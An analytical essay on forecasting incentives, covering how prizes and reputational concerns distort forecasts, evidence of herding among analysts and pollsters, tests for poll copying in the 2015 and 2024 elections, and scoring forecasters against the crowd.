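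| What the forecaster is rewarded for | Weight on private signal | Her forecast | Squared error of one forecaster | Squared error of a large crowd's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.50 | 2.00% | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Half accuracy, half closeness to the others | 0.33 | 2.33% | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| Reputation, if employers take her at her word | 0.25 | 2.50% | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| Being closest, among many contestants | 0.62 | 1.76% | 0.53 | 0.15 |

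The prize makes each forecaster a little less accurate but makes the crowd's average more accurate, because exaggeration partly offsets the error in the public expectation, which honest forecasters all share. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, report that Lichtendahl and others proved a similar result in 2013. They add that an organiser can get this benefit without exaggerated forecasts by collecting honest ones and pushing their average away from the middle, which in practice consistently beats simple averaging.

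### Contests with many questions

Prizes distort probabilities in much the same way. Lichtendahl and Winkler showed this in 2007 for two forecasters and one event, with each caring partly about her own score and partly about beating the other. As Witkowski and colleagues summarise it, forecasters who care about rank typically report more extreme probabilities than they believe.

For example, suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability 0.8 and knows that her rival will report 0.9. If she reports 0.8, she will have the better score only if the event doesn't happen, so she has a 20% chance of winning. Reporting 0.91 raises that to 80%. Her expected Brier score worsens only slightly, from 0.16 to 0.17.

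Even a contestant who knows nothing can benefit when both contestants forecast dishonestly. Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024), in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions*, analyze a contest in which one contestant knows an event's true probability and the other has no information. The informed contestant rounds her forecast to 0 or 1, and the other picks 0 or 1 at random. If the true probability is 0.7, the uninformed contestant wins 40% of the time, compared with 30% if both were honest.

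Some contestants plan for this openly. Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions, runs an annual contest to predict the results of an American college basketball tournament. Andrew Landgraf won in 2017 after building one model of the games and another of what his competitors were likely to submit. He then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five. Witkowski and colleagues object that this approach makes forecasts less honest and diverts effort from predicting the event to predicting rivals.

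Simulations by Sempere and Lawsen partly support the common reply that exaggeration helps only when there are few questions, because luck averages out in a long contest. They put a perfect forecaster into a five-question tournament with about 30 others, where the top three win prizes. She won a prize 13.5% of the time when she was honest, 16.2% when she distorted one forecast and 17.3% when she distorted two. Luck probably inflates these gains somewhat, because they picked the best of many distortions they tried. With ten or more questions, distorting a single forecast helped much less.

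Monroe and colleagues show that the reply is wrong in general, because a contestant who is well ahead has a reason to understate her confidence. Suppose there are 32 questions, and on each one she knows that a particular answer has probability 0.7. Her rivals know nothing and always report 0.5. If she reports 0.7, she beats them as long as the less likely answer comes true at most 12 times, which gives her an 87% chance of winning. If she reports 0.6, she still wins if it comes true up to 14 times, and her chance rises to 97%. Her expected score is worse, but it varies less, so she is less likely to lose her lead.

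They prove that this kind of hedging persists no matter how many questions there are. For instance, if the probability is 0.9, there are at least 32 questions, and the others are nearly honest, reporting 0.7 every time is strictly better than staying close to 0.9. But the gain can be tiny. With 32 questions and rivals who all report 0.5, a contestant who honestly reports 0.9 already wins more than 99.9% of the time, so she may not bother to hedge.

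When two contestants are evenly matched and unsure of each other's forecasts, each extra point improves a contestant's chance of winning by about the same amount, so she does best by trying to score well. Monroe and colleagues prove that both will report nearly what they believe, with smaller departures in longer contests. They expect a good forecaster in a larger field to have a reason to exaggerate again, because she has to beat the luckiest of several good rivals.

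### Paying for relative error

An organiser who wants honest forecasts could drop the prize and pay each forecaster according to her relative-error score. If the underlying score is proper, her best report is still what she believes.

A contest organizer can keep a single prize if he awards it by lottery. Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest can strictly reward honesty if it picks the winner without any randomness, so they use relative-error scores to set each forecaster's chance of winning. With two forecasters, each gets a chance of one half, plus half the amount by which her Brier score is better than her rival's. A forecaster who believes the probability is 0.8 and faces a rival who reports 0.9 has a 50.5% chance of winning if she is honest and a 49.9% chance if she reports 0.91.

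The drawback is that the better forecaster wins barely more than half the time. For longer contests, Witkowski and colleagues suggest holding a lottery on each question and giving the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. With enough questions, this almost always picks the best forecaster, but the number needed can be enormous. If every question were like this one, with a true probability of 0.8 and honest reports of 0.8 and 0.9, the better forecaster would have about an 84% chance of having the better total score after 64 questions, but she would need about 10,000 lotteries to have the same chance of winning the prize.

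Paying for relative error also makes copying safe. If a forecaster reports the average of the other forecasts, her Brier score beats their average score by exactly the variance of their forecasts, whatever happens. Suppose the others report 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. If she copies their average of 0.6, her relative-error score is certain to be −0.007, where lower is better. If she reports her true belief of 0.8, her score will be −0.127 if the event happens and +0.273 if it does not. By her own estimate, honesty gives her a better expected score, −0.047, but also a 20% chance of a poor result. Someone who will lose her job after a poor result, and gets little extra for a good one, may sensibly prefer to copy.

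Copying the average is also safe under Metaculus's logarithmic Peer score, because the logarithm of an average is never lower than the average of the logarithms. But copying the median can backfire. If the others report 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9 and the event happens, someone who reports the median of 0.1 scores lower than the others do on average. Still, copying seems to work well enough in practice. In Sempere and Lawsen's paper, one of the two, a top-50 forecaster on Metaculus, guessed that a newcomer could reach the top 100 within a few months by copying the crowd's median on every question. The guess was about the points system that Metaculus used in 2021, which rewarded people for answering many questions.

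A forecaster can't change the others' scores with her own report, but she can by sharing what she knows. Any comment that helps the others makes her look worse by comparison. Sempere and Lawsen found that nine of the ten highest-ranked forecasters on Metaculus had commented on no more than 21% of the questions they answered. One top-ten forecaster said they had learned to comment less, especially in tournaments with cash prizes. We can't tell how often these forecasters would have commented without competition, but the organisers of one tournament with $50,000 in prizes required at least three comments from each participant.

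Subtracting the crowd's score does not repair a bad scoring rule either. Good Judgment Open's rule remains improper because of how it treats questions that close early, as an example from Sempere and Lawsen shows. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening within two weeks. If it doesn't happen by then, it won't happen at all, but the question stays open for a year. A forecaster reports *r* for the first two weeks and then 0. If the event happens, the question closes and those two weeks make up her whole score. If it doesn't, they make up only 2/52 of it. Her expected score is therefore

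0.1 × (1 − *r*)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × *r*²

This is lowest when *r* is 0.74, although she believes 0.1. The site could restore the honest answer by dividing by the planned 52 weeks in both cases. The distortion can be larger still. If the event could happen only on the first day of a two-year question and she gives it a 1% chance, her best report is 88%. (Sempere and Lawsen print 99.86% for this case, apparently because they left the 1% out of part of the sum.)

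They found that forecasts on a real question, whether Thailand's prime minister would leave office within about six months, started too high in just the way the rule rewards. They doubt that anyone did this on purpose. People who look at their scores may learn to forecast this way without working out why it raises them.

### Do analysts and economists herd?

Researchers can follow the careers of stock analysts, who forecast companies' earnings for brokerage houses. Hong, Kubik and Solomon (2000), in *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts*, found that inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs over inaccurate forecasts. They were also more likely to lose them over forecasts that departed from the consensus, even after controlling for accuracy. This would make sense if employers treat an outlier as a sign of poor judgement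 until they know the analyst better.

Analysts also seem to get bolder as they become established. Hong and colleagues (1998), in an earlier version of the study, found that older analysts departed further from the consensus than younger ones and tended to publish earlier. Clement and Tse (2005), in *Financial Analyst Characteristics and Herding Behavior in Forecasting*, found that analysts were more likely to make bold forecasts if they had more experience, had been more accurate in the past or worked for larger brokerages. According to Ottaviani and Sørensen, Lamont also found in 2002 that older economic forecasters deviated more from the consensus.

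Employers also care which way an analyst departs from the consensus. Hong and Kubik, in *Analyzing the Analysts*, followed about 12,000 analysts at 600 brokerages between 1983 and 2000. Accurate analysts were more likely to move to a prestigious firm, but among equally accurate analysts, those who were more optimistic than the consensus were more likely to make such a move. When analysts covered stocks that their own firm had underwritten, their career prospects depended more on optimism and less on accuracy. An analyst who raises her forecast to please her firm may look like a herder if her original forecast was below the consensus, or bold if it was above.

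Prizes matter to analysts as well. Yin and Zhang, in *Tournaments of Financial Analysts*, treat analysts as competing for places in an "All-star" ranking and for advancement within their firms. In data from 1991 to 2007, analysts who were behind partway through a contest were more likely to become bolder than those who were ahead. The difference was greater when less time remained, as it would be if they were taking risks to catch up. It was also greater among inexperienced analysts, so even those with the most to fear from making bold forecasts may make them when they are behind.

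None of these comparisons shows that anyone misreports their beliefs. Young analysts may stay close to the consensus because they have little information of their own. An honest forecaster gives more weight to a more precise signal, so analysts who learn with experience would move away from the consensus even if they were honest. The dismissals are evidence that young analysts have a motive to herd, but they are weaker evidence that young analysts actually do so.

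Clustering alone doesn't show that forecasters are herding, either. Ottaviani and Sørensen plot economists' growth forecasts from *Business Week*'s annual survey for 1972 to 2004, and the forecasts vary less than actual growth. They say that the press often takes this for herding, but that honest forecasts would also vary less than growth, because a forecaster with imperfect information should stay closer to the usual growth rate than actual growth does.

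A better test checks which side of the forecast the outcome falls on. Bernhardt, Campello and Kutsoati used such a test in *Who Herds?*, a 2006 paper on analysts. Suppose the consensus is 3% and a forecaster with private information forecasts a lower figure. If she is honest, the outcome should be above her forecast about as often as below it. If she has herded, her real estimate is lower than her forecast, so the outcome should usually be below her forecast. If she has exaggerated, the outcome should usually be above it.

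In the growth example, a forecaster with a signal of 1% thinks growth is equally likely to be above or below 2%. If she shades her forecast to 2.5% to protect her reputation, growth will be above it only 24% of the time. If she exaggerates to 1.76% to win a prize, growth will be above it 63% of the time. The researchers measure how often outcomes are above forecasts that were below the consensus, and how often they are below forecasts that were above it, then average the two frequencies. Averaging keeps general optimism, or a shock that hits every company, from looking like herding, because each raises one frequency and lowers the other.

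According to Ottaviani and Sørensen, the studies that best control for public information and shared shocks find clear exaggeration among earnings analysts. Analysts who publish late tend to move too far from the consensus in the direction of their private information. This can be true even if employers punish bold young analysts, because the age comparisons show only that young analysts are less bold than older ones. Both groups could still be exaggerating, the young by less.

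The test can't show why analysts exaggerate. They might be competing for attention, or they might know that they are good and want to show it. Overconfidence would produce the same result, since an analyst who overestimates her information will give it too much weight while sincerely reporting what she believes. *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2011) combines reputation, competition and bias in a single model that researchers can fit to data, which seems more promising than looking for one motive behind every forecast.

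The evidence on economists is less settled. Ottaviani and Sørensen report that most studies find forecasters putting too much weight on their own information, but that Keane and Runkle questioned whether the results were statistically significant. A single surprise, such as an oil shock, can make every forecaster wrong in the same direction, so fifty forecasts for one year provide much less evidence than fifty independent ones.

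The Survey of Professional Forecasters is anonymous so that economists can say what they really think without a prize or a job at stake. But Ottaviani and Sørensen report that Stark found in 1997 that its members faced incentives similar to those in signed surveys. One likely reason is that, according to Keane and Runkle, they submit the same forecasts they sell to clients.

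## Pollster ratings and tests for copying among polls

Pollsters, like stock analysts, receive ratings. The best-known American ratings came from FiveThirtyEight (later 538), a site that Nate Silver founded and ABC News closed in 2025. Silver still publishes his own ratings, which covered more than 500 pollsters by January 2026, according to Marquette University's *Marquette Law School Poll again ranked No. 2* (2026). Forecasters can use such ratings to decide how much weight to give each firm's polls, so a firm that loses points for disagreeing with the others may also lose influence.

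### Comparing firms that poll different races

A firm's average miss alone is a poor measure of its skill, because some elections are harder to poll than others. *So, how did the polls do in 2024?* (2025), a review in Silver's newsletter, Silver Bulletin, reports that polls since 1998 missed the final margin by an average of 5.9 points, compared with 3.4 points for polls of the 2024 presidential general election. Primaries produce the largest errors, partly because voters who like several candidates can switch at the last minute.

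The ratings in 538's *What are the best pollsters in America?* (2024) allow for this by comparing each firm with an imaginary "replacement-level" pollster that polled all the same contests. A firm that missed by 4 points on average where the replacement-level pollster would have missed by 5 would score −1, and negative scores are good. This is a relative-error score with an imaginary firm in place of the crowd. Silver Bulletin's similar "Advanced Plus-Minus" compares a firm's error with other firms' errors in the same election and adjusts for how hard each race is to poll.

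Besides error, 538 scores bias, meaning a tendency to overestimate the same party. Its launch article uses the example of the 2020 presidential election, which Joe Biden won by 4 points nationally. Pollster A had him ahead by 6, 7 and 8, so its average error and its bias were both 3 points. Pollster B had him ahead by 8 and 12 and behind by 2. Its average error was 6 points, but its bias was 2 because its misses partly cancelled out. Someone who averages many polls may value B's lower bias, because averaging removes scattered errors but not errors in the same direction.

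Morris (2024) describes the ratings he designed for 540 polling organisations in *A revised method for measuring pollster quality, now published at 538*. Some of these organisations had published few polls. The final rating combines accuracy with transparency, which 538 measures by checking whether a firm publishes details such as its question wording. The site also warned readers not to take exact ranks seriously. When it recalculated the ratings 1,000 times, each time with a random subset of every firm's polls, many firms moved a long way up or down the list.

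### When the firm that disagrees is closer to the truth

In its launch article, 538 explained why it scored bias with a hypothetical race in which most polls overestimate the Democrat by 10 points while Pollster C overestimates the Republican by 5. Pollster C is more accurate, but 538 suggested that something might be wrong with its methods and that its success might not last.

Suppose there are ten firms and the election ends in a tie. Nine firms had the Democrat ahead by 10, and C had the Republican ahead by 5. The table shows how each would do under three scores, all in percentage points, with lower scores better. (The deviation score here is the plain distance from the others' average, without squaring.)

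| Score | Pollster C | Each of the other nine |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute error | 5 | 10 |
| Relative error | −5 | +0.6 |
| Deviation score | 15 | 1.7 |

C ranks first under the two scores that use the result and last under the deviation score. If a forecaster dropped C for being an outlier, the error of the polling average would rise from 8.5 points to 10.

It is unclear which kind of comparison 538 made when it scored bias. In the launch article's examples, bias is the gap between a firm's polls and the result, and an older FiveThirtyEight codebook defines it the same way. But FiveThirtyEight's codebook for the 2024 ratings lists a "Predictive Plus-Minus" for bias, which implies a further comparison with other pollsters. The formula is left to a separate methodology, and the order of its steps makes a big difference.

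One possibility is to ignore the direction of each bias before comparing them. C's bias of 5 is then 5 points better than the others' bias of 10. The other possibility is to keep the directions and subtract one bias from the other:

(C's poll − result) − (others' average − result) = C's poll − others' average

The result cancels out, leaving C's distance from the other polls. This is a deviation score, even though both biases were first measured against the result. Neither the launch article nor the codebook makes clear which order 538 used.

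The suspicion about C is reasonable. 538 argued that the direction of polling bias changes unpredictably between elections. If C's methods always put it 15 points to the Republican side of the other firms, and next time the others overestimate the Republican by 10, C will be wrong by 25. If the others underestimated the Republican by 10 just as often, C's average error would be 15 points and everyone else's 10. But C may instead have found a better way to reach Republican voters. More elections would help to tell these explanations apart, and a rating could do so from C's own errors, without penalizing C for disagreeing with other firms.

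Silver Bulletin finds that polls overestimated Democrats in three straight presidential elections, by 3 points in 2016, 4.7 in 2020 and 2.9 in 2024. OnMessage and AtlasIntel, two of the most accurate firms in 2024 with average errors of 1.2 and 1.5 points, had Donald Trump leading nationally and in most or all of the battleground states. AtlasIntel became Silver Bulletin's highest-rated pollster. A deviation score would have counted against both firms wherever they differed from pollsters that underestimated Trump.

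Their success doesn't prove that their methods were better, though. *An Evaluation of the 2024 General Election Polls*, a report by Pasek, Mercer and colleagues for a task force of the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), found that Republican-affiliated firms were slightly more accurate than others. The task force suggested that these firms may release Republican-friendly numbers in most elections, which would make them look accurate only when other polls overstate Democratic support.

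### How copying can improve a pollster's rating

Rating polling firms by how well they predict the result does not remove the incentive to herd, because a forecaster trying to predict the result should use every poll available. But readers of a new poll want to know what that firm learned from the people it interviewed. They can average the polls themselves, but this helps only if each poll adds something new.

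To see how the two aims conflict, suppose ten firms each interview a random sample of 800 people in an even race. The standard deviation of one candidate's share is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 800), or 1.77 percentage points. One candidate loses every point the other gains, so the standard deviation of the margin between them is twice as large, about 3.5 points.

If all ten firms publish what they found, the typical error is 3.5 points for a single poll and 1.1 for the average of the ten. Suppose instead that they publish in turn, and each firm after the first reports a number halfway between its own finding and the average of the polls already out. The typical error of a single poll falls to 2.3 points, but that of the average rises to 1.5, because later polls repeat part of the early polls' errors.

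Silver describes herding as a tragedy of the commons because it makes individual polls more accurate on average but makes the average of all the polls less accurate. A rating based only on each firm's error will reward the copiers. Their employers may reward them too, for the reasons given in the reputational models.

A long record gives a firm some protection when it publishes an outlier. Ann Selzer's final Iowa poll in 2024 showed Kamala Harris ahead in a state that Trump won by 13 points. Her firm had the largest average error of that cycle, yet Silver Bulletin still gave it a B+ because its polls over the previous decades had been so good. A new firm has no earlier results to offset a miss that large.

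### Penalising firms for being too close

Silver's ratings also include a herding penalty, which works in the opposite direction to a deviation score. It measures how far a firm's polls are, on average, from the average of earlier polls of the same races. The firm loses points if that distance is smaller than the minimum that sampling error should produce.

Honest polls of 800 people in an even race would differ from a perfectly accurate polling average by about 2.8 points on average. (For errors that follow a bell curve, the average distance is about 0.8 times the standard deviation.) A firm whose average difference over many polls was 1.5 points or less would look suspicious.

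A pollster that copies could evade the penalty by adding a random number with a standard deviation of 3.5 points to the polling average and publishing the result. Its polls would then be as far from the average as honest ones, but it would lose the accuracy it had gained by copying, because when the average is right, every point of distance from it is a point of error. The penalty therefore removes much of the reward for copying, even for a firm that evades it. The penalty cannot detect a firm that makes up its polls this way and saves the cost of the interviews.

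A firm could also differ sharply from other polls only in races that few people follow. If it was 1 point from the polling average in nine prominent races and 20 points away in an obscure one, its average distance would be 2.9 points, enough to escape suspicion. The obscure race would hurt its accuracy score, but a firm that mainly fears embarrassment might accept that.

A more serious problem is that an honest firm may stay close to the average because its polls are precise. Sample size is easy to allow for. A sample of 3,200 has half the sampling error of a sample of 800, so its expected distance from the average is also half as large. Weighting is harder, because it can make a poll much less variable without adding interviews.

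Suppose half of the voters chose each party at the last election and 89% of each group will stay loyal this time. A random sample may contain too many of one party's past voters by luck. A pollster who asks people how they voted can count each group as half of the electorate, which removes that luck and leaves only the uncertainty about who has switched. With these numbers, past vote explains about 60% of the variance in current voting, so the standard deviation of the margin falls from 3.5 points to

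3.54 × √0.4 = 2.2

This firm's polls would be about 1.8 points from an accurate polling average, compared with the 2.8 expected from sample size alone. A penalty that didn't account for weighting would punish an honest firm for copying.

### Were there too many close polls in 2024?

This problem is central to the argument about the 2024 presidential election, when swing-state polls agreed so closely that many people suspected herding. Silver made the best-known case that it had occurred. *PollWatch 2024, Part XIV* (2024) reports that he found 193 of 249 swing-state polls, or 78%, had the candidates within 2.5 points of each other. Hot Air's *Nate Silver* (2024), a post on a conservative blog, quotes his estimate that only about 55% should have been that close with a typical sample of 800, even if the race was tied. He put the odds of so many close polls at one in 9.5 trillion.

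Silver was also suspicious because pollsters had badly underestimated Trump in 2016 and 2020 and had good reason to fear doing it again. He singled out Emerson, which he said almost never published a survey that defied the conventional wisdom. The polls were also more accurate than random sampling alone would predict. 538's *2024 polls were accurate but still underestimated Trump* (2024) reports that polls in six of the seven main swing states missed the margin by an average of 2.2 points. Perfectly unbiased random samples of 800 would have missed by about 2.8.

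So something was making the polls vary less than simple random samples would. But the trillion-to-one odds assume that each poll is a simple random sample, and polls weighted on past vote are not. Wang (2024), in *Herding, or judgment?*, made the same objection on election day, warning that people could mistake reweighting for herding. The table shows how much difference this weighting could make if the race was exactly tied and every sample had 800 people.

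| Variance explained by past vote | Standard deviation of the margin | Polls within 2.5 points of a tie |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 points | 52% |
| 60% | 2.2 points | 74% |
| 80% | 1.6 points | 89% |

If every firm had used the 60% kind of weighting, the chance of at least 193 close polls out of 249 would have been about one in ten. The true expected number of close polls was probably lower than this calculation implies, because some firms did not use past vote, no state was exactly tied, and firms differ in their methods. Still, under this one plausible assumption, a result that seemed impossible is only slightly unusual.

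The AAPOR task force, which reported in October 2025, agreed that the polls were unusually close together. Pasek and colleagues calculated the standard deviation of the margins within each battleground state with at least five polls in the last two weeks. It averaged 2.3 points in 2024, down from 3.3 in 2020 and 3.5 in 2016. They attributed the fall to firms using more similar methods, including samples drawn from voter files and weighting on partisanship or past vote.

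The figure of 2.3 is very near the 2.2 that sampling error alone would produce if past vote explained 60% of the variance. Real polls should vary more than that because firms also differ in method, but with samples of 800, those differences could have a standard deviation of only about half a point. If past vote explained 80%, the standard deviation could be 1.7 points, which is much easier to believe. The spread of the polls therefore can't show whether firms copied one another unless we know how they weighted their polls.

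The task force had better evidence on that, because some firms supplied the raw answers behind their polls. Pasek and colleagues reweighted these samples, using the same demographic targets and 2020 results for all of them. Before weighting, the standard deviation of the polls' errors was about 7.5 points. The task force's weights reduced it to about 4, and the firms' own weights reduced it to 4.8. So an outside team that wasn't trying to match any published poll produced at least as much agreement as the firms did.

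This is good evidence that ordinary weighting can produce the agreement people had noticed. But it covers only 59 samples, and the firms that shared their data were not a random selection. A firm that had been adjusting its results to match others would have had little reason to volunteer. The task force also included people from polling organisations, such as the director of the Marquette poll, so it was partly judging its own profession.

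Weighting and copying also overlap. Talking Points Memo's *Miscellaneous Thoughts on Polling* describes how an honest pollster might react if she found one candidate ahead by 10 points when other polls had Harris ahead nationally by 2 to 4. She would suspect a bad sample, look through it, find too few people in some group and reweight. The correction might be justified, but if she looks for mistakes only when her result seems odd, her polls will drift towards the others even though she could defend every change.

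### Does the spread shrink as election day approaches?

Another test follows the spread of the polls through a campaign. Votamatic, an election-forecasting site, described such a test for the 2012 US presidential race. If firms are copying one another, their polls should get closer to the consensus as more polls appear. A firm's usual methods, and any precision they bring, are present from the start, so they should not cause this convergence.

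The final polls before the 2015 British general election showed the Conservatives and Labour about level, but the Conservatives won by more than six points. The polling industry's inquiry, led by the survey methodologist Patrick Sturgis, blamed unrepresentative samples for most of the error. It also found that the polls varied less than their sample sizes implied and that their variance fell as election day approached. This pattern was consistent with herding, which the inquiry could not rule out. The inquiry made no finding of malpractice, and its definition of herding included methodological decisions that pollsters might have made in good faith.

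The spread among polls can also fall without any copying. Firms may use larger samples for their final polls, and they may change their methods when they start asking who is likely to vote. Talking Points Memo also points out that voters make up their minds in the last weeks, which may explain some of the convergence.

### Comparing a poll with earlier and later polls

Pollsters can copy only polls that are already out, and the AAPOR task force used this fact to test directly for herding. For each 2024 poll, Pasek and colleagues measured its distance from the average of other firms' polls in the seven days before its release and from their average in the seven days after. The two distances should be about equal unless the pollster copied, in which case the poll should be closer to the earlier average.

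The study found no general difference between a poll's distance from earlier polls and its distance from later ones. One firm's polls were significantly closer to the earlier polls, and the results were similar after adjustment for each firm's usual lean towards one party. A single firm is weak evidence of copying, because a test with the usual 5% threshold will flag about one honest firm in twenty by chance.

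Unlike the measures of spread, the test doesn't count weighting on past vote as copying, because such weighting brings a poll closer to the earlier and later polls alike. But the test works only if the earlier and later averages differ. Suppose the polling average is a 1-point lead throughout, and a firm finds a 5-point lead in its own interviews but publishes 3. Its poll is 2 points from both the earlier and the later average, so the test can't detect that the firm changed its result.

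The test was of little use in the 2024 campaign because opinion changed so little. Pasek and colleagues note that the polls moved only slightly, even after Biden withdrew and after the attempts to assassinate Trump. When opinion is steady, most of the difference between two weekly averages comes from sampling error, and that error shrinks as more polls enter the averages.

A rough calculation shows that a firm could copy substantially without being caught. Suppose opinion is steady and the firm always moves its result halfway towards the average of ten honest polls from the week before. Ten more honest polls appear in the week after. With samples of 800 and no weighting on past vote, the firm's polls will be about 1.5 points from the earlier average and 1.7 from the later one. The test would need roughly 200 of the firm's polls to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the copying, and most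 firms publish far fewer.

The test gets weaker if everyone copies, because the later polls then reflect much of the earlier average and the two averages are even closer together. If all the firms move halfway, the difference between the distances falls to about 0.05 points, and detecting it reliably takes more than 1,000 polls. The task force collected 2,631 polls from 2024, so its overall result is evidence against heavy copying across the industry. But those polls came from many different contests, some with few other polls to compare, and milder copying would be even harder to detect.

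A large shift in opinion would make copying easier to detect. If a candidate's lead fell from 5 points to 1 within a week, a firm that was still copying the old average would lag behind the later polls. But an honest firm might lag too, because interviews take several days. A poll released on Friday may describe what people thought on Monday, so the test could mistake slow fieldwork for copying.

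### Polls that never appear

All of these tests use published polls, and a firm can herd without changing any numbers by withholding polls that look wrong. Suppose honest polls have a standard deviation of 3.5 points and firms withhold any that are more than 4.5 points from the average. They would withhold about a fifth of their polls, and the rest would have a standard deviation of 2.3 points, the same as the task force found in the battleground states.

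The before-and-after test would also have trouble detecting this. If the average doesn't change, a poll too far from the earlier polls is also too far from the later ones, so withholding it reduces both distances equally. Reweighting the raw data would not help either, because the firm would have supplied data only for the polls it published. Pasek and colleagues acknowledge that public polls are not a random sample of all polls and that some sponsors release a result only when it suits them. Their conclusion that the agreement "does not appear to be a result of herding" is therefore too strong for unpublished polls, because their tests provide very little evidence about them.

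Pollsters do sometimes withhold polls that differ from the rest, though it is hard to say how often. The day before the 2015 British election, the polling firm Survation completed a poll with the Conservatives on 37% and Labour on 31%, almost exactly the eventual result. Survation did not publish it because it was so far from everyone else's polls. Damian Lyons Lowe, the firm's chief executive, revealed the poll after the election and admitted that he had "chickened out". If he had said nothing, an outsider could have learned of the poll only if the firm had registered it in advance.

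## Using the crowd's forecast in place of the outcome

A score based on closeness to the other polls would have ranked Survation's unpublished 2015 poll near the bottom, although it was almost exactly right. In many other elections the same score might rank pollsters sensibly, because most of the firms far from the average would have made mistakes. Whether a crowd's forecast can replace the outcome depends on which errors its members share. If the organiser pays forecasters by the score, it also depends on what each forecaster knows that the others don't.

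### When closeness measures skill

Suppose for now that the forecasters don't know about the score and report what they believe. Each question has a true probability, and every report equals that probability plus an error. Write *e* for one forecaster's error and *u* for the error in the average of the others. She is *e* − *u* away from that average, so over many questions

average of (*e* − *u*)² = average of *e*² + average of *u*² − 2 × (average of *eu*)

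The organiser wants the average of *e*², which is the amount the forecaster's errors add to her Brier score. If her errors are independent of other people's, and errors average zero, the last term disappears. That leaves her own error variance plus the crowd's, and in a large crowd the crowd's variance is nearly the same for everyone. Ranking forecasters by closeness to the crowd then gives the same order as ranking them by accuracy.

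(The crowd's part differs slightly between forecasters, because each one's average leaves out her own report. With *n* forecasters, this multiplies the gap between any two people's scores by 1 − 1/(*n* − 1)², so the order survives if there are at least three. Two forecasters are always equally far from each other.)

Scoring against the crowd's forecast can also be less noisy than scoring against the outcome. In the earlier example of an event with a true probability of 0.8, an overconfident forecaster who said 0.95 got a better Brier score than one who said 0.8 whenever the event happened. If the organiser measures distance from the crowd instead, the forecaster who said 0.8 always scores better, provided the crowd's average is below 0.875.

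All this fails if the crowd shares a bias. The table compares two forecasters when almost everyone overestimates probabilities by 0.10.

| | Typical forecaster | Forecaster without the bias |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | +0.10 | 0 |
| Variance of her other errors | 0.0025 | 0.0064 |
| Expected squared error | 0.0125 | 0.0064 |
| Expected squared distance from a large crowd's average | 0.0025 | 0.0164 |

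The forecaster without the bias has about half the squared error of the typical forecaster, but her deviation score is more than six times as bad. Asking more questions would only make the organiser more confident in the wrong ranking.

Shared errors cause a similar problem even when they average zero. In *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) imagine 20 equally skilled forecasters, 19 of whom use the same information and enter the same forecast. The twentieth uses different information and enters a different forecast. When each forecast is compared with the average of the other 19, hers is 19 times as far away as anyone else's, although she is just as skilled and is the only one adding new information.

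### How well closeness has predicted accuracy

Researchers can use old tournament data, where the outcomes are known, to test closeness as a measure of skill. Himmelstein and colleagues asked people to forecast 11 events in politics, economics and public health, five times each at three-week intervals. Atanasov and Himmelstein's chapter summarising the results gives the number of forecasters as 175 in one place and 75 in another. Himmelstein's team split the events into groups of five and six, in all 462 possible ways, to see whether closeness on some events predicted accuracy on others.

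Atanasov and Himmelstein also ran a larger test, with 515 members of the Good Judgment Project who had worked alone. They randomly split each person's questions into two halves and compared closeness with Brier scores adjusted for question difficulty. The table shows the correlations from both studies.

| Measure of skill | Correlation with accuracy on the same questions | Correlation with accuracy on other questions |
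|---|---|---|
| Closeness, 11 events | 0.66 | 0.44 |
| Closeness, Good Judgment Project | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| Closeness of first forecasts only, Good Judgment Project | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Accuracy itself, Good Judgment Project | | 0.74 |

Closeness to the crowd's forecast predicted accuracy on other questions better than any other tested measure that doesn't need outcomes. The size of people's updates had a correlation of 0.45 with accuracy (smaller updates went with better accuracy), and intelligence test scores had a correlation of 0.27. First forecasts are especially useful when an organiser needs scores quickly, because he can score them as soon as a few people have answered.

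Some of the gap between 0.60 and a perfect correlation is chance, since nobody answered an unlimited number of questions. The usual correction divides the correlation by the square root of the two measures' reliabilities, meaning how well each one predicts itself from one half of the questions to the other. These were 0.81 for closeness and 0.74 for accuracy, which gives

0.60 / √(0.81 × 0.74) = 0.77

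So even with unlimited questions, closeness would probably not match accuracy perfectly. Part of what it measures is a lasting habit of agreeing with other people. (This is a rough estimate, because it assumes that luck on one half of the questions has nothing to do with luck on the other.)

Himmelstein and colleagues found that closeness to the crowd was slightly better at telling poor forecasters apart than strong ones. This makes sense because a forecaster can be far from it through carelessness or through unusual insight, and carelessness is more common. An organiser could more safely use closeness to drop the worst forecasters than to choose the best.

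The Good Judgment Project also suited this method because its crowd was usually right. Liu, Wang and Chen (2023) report in *Surrogate Scoring Rules* that the majority favoured the correct answer on 90% to 96% of the yes/no questions in four years of the project's data. In seven datasets from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), on subjects such as state capitals and the prices of artworks, the figure ranged from 58% to 76%. When the majority is wrong, scoring against the crowd's forecast penalises forecasters who know better, because their forecasts are further from it.

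The Good Judgment Project's leaderboard used Brier scores, so forecasters gained nothing by being close to the crowd. The correlations therefore show how well closeness to the crowd measures skill when forecasters have no reason to aim for it.

### When a forecaster can expect to gain from honesty

In *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules*, Witkowski and colleagues work out when an organiser can pay people for closeness to a proxy without giving them a reason to lie. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability *p*, reports *r*, and pays a penalty of (*r* − *Q*)², where *Q* is the proxy. As with any deviation score, she does best by reporting the value she expects *Q* to have. She therefore reports *p* only if

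expected value of *Q* = *p*

They prove that this condition is both necessary and sufficient for the squared penalty. The proxy has to match her probability only on average and may differ from it on every question. The outcome itself meets the condition, because it is 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise, which averages *p*, so the ordinary Brier score is a special case of their rule. Other penalties need other conditions. With absolute instead of squared distance, for instance, the median of the proxy would have to equal *p*.

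The crowd's forecast must be right on average given everything the forecaster being scored knows. A crowd can be right on average over a hundred questions and still fail this condition on every one of them for a forecaster who has read more than the others.

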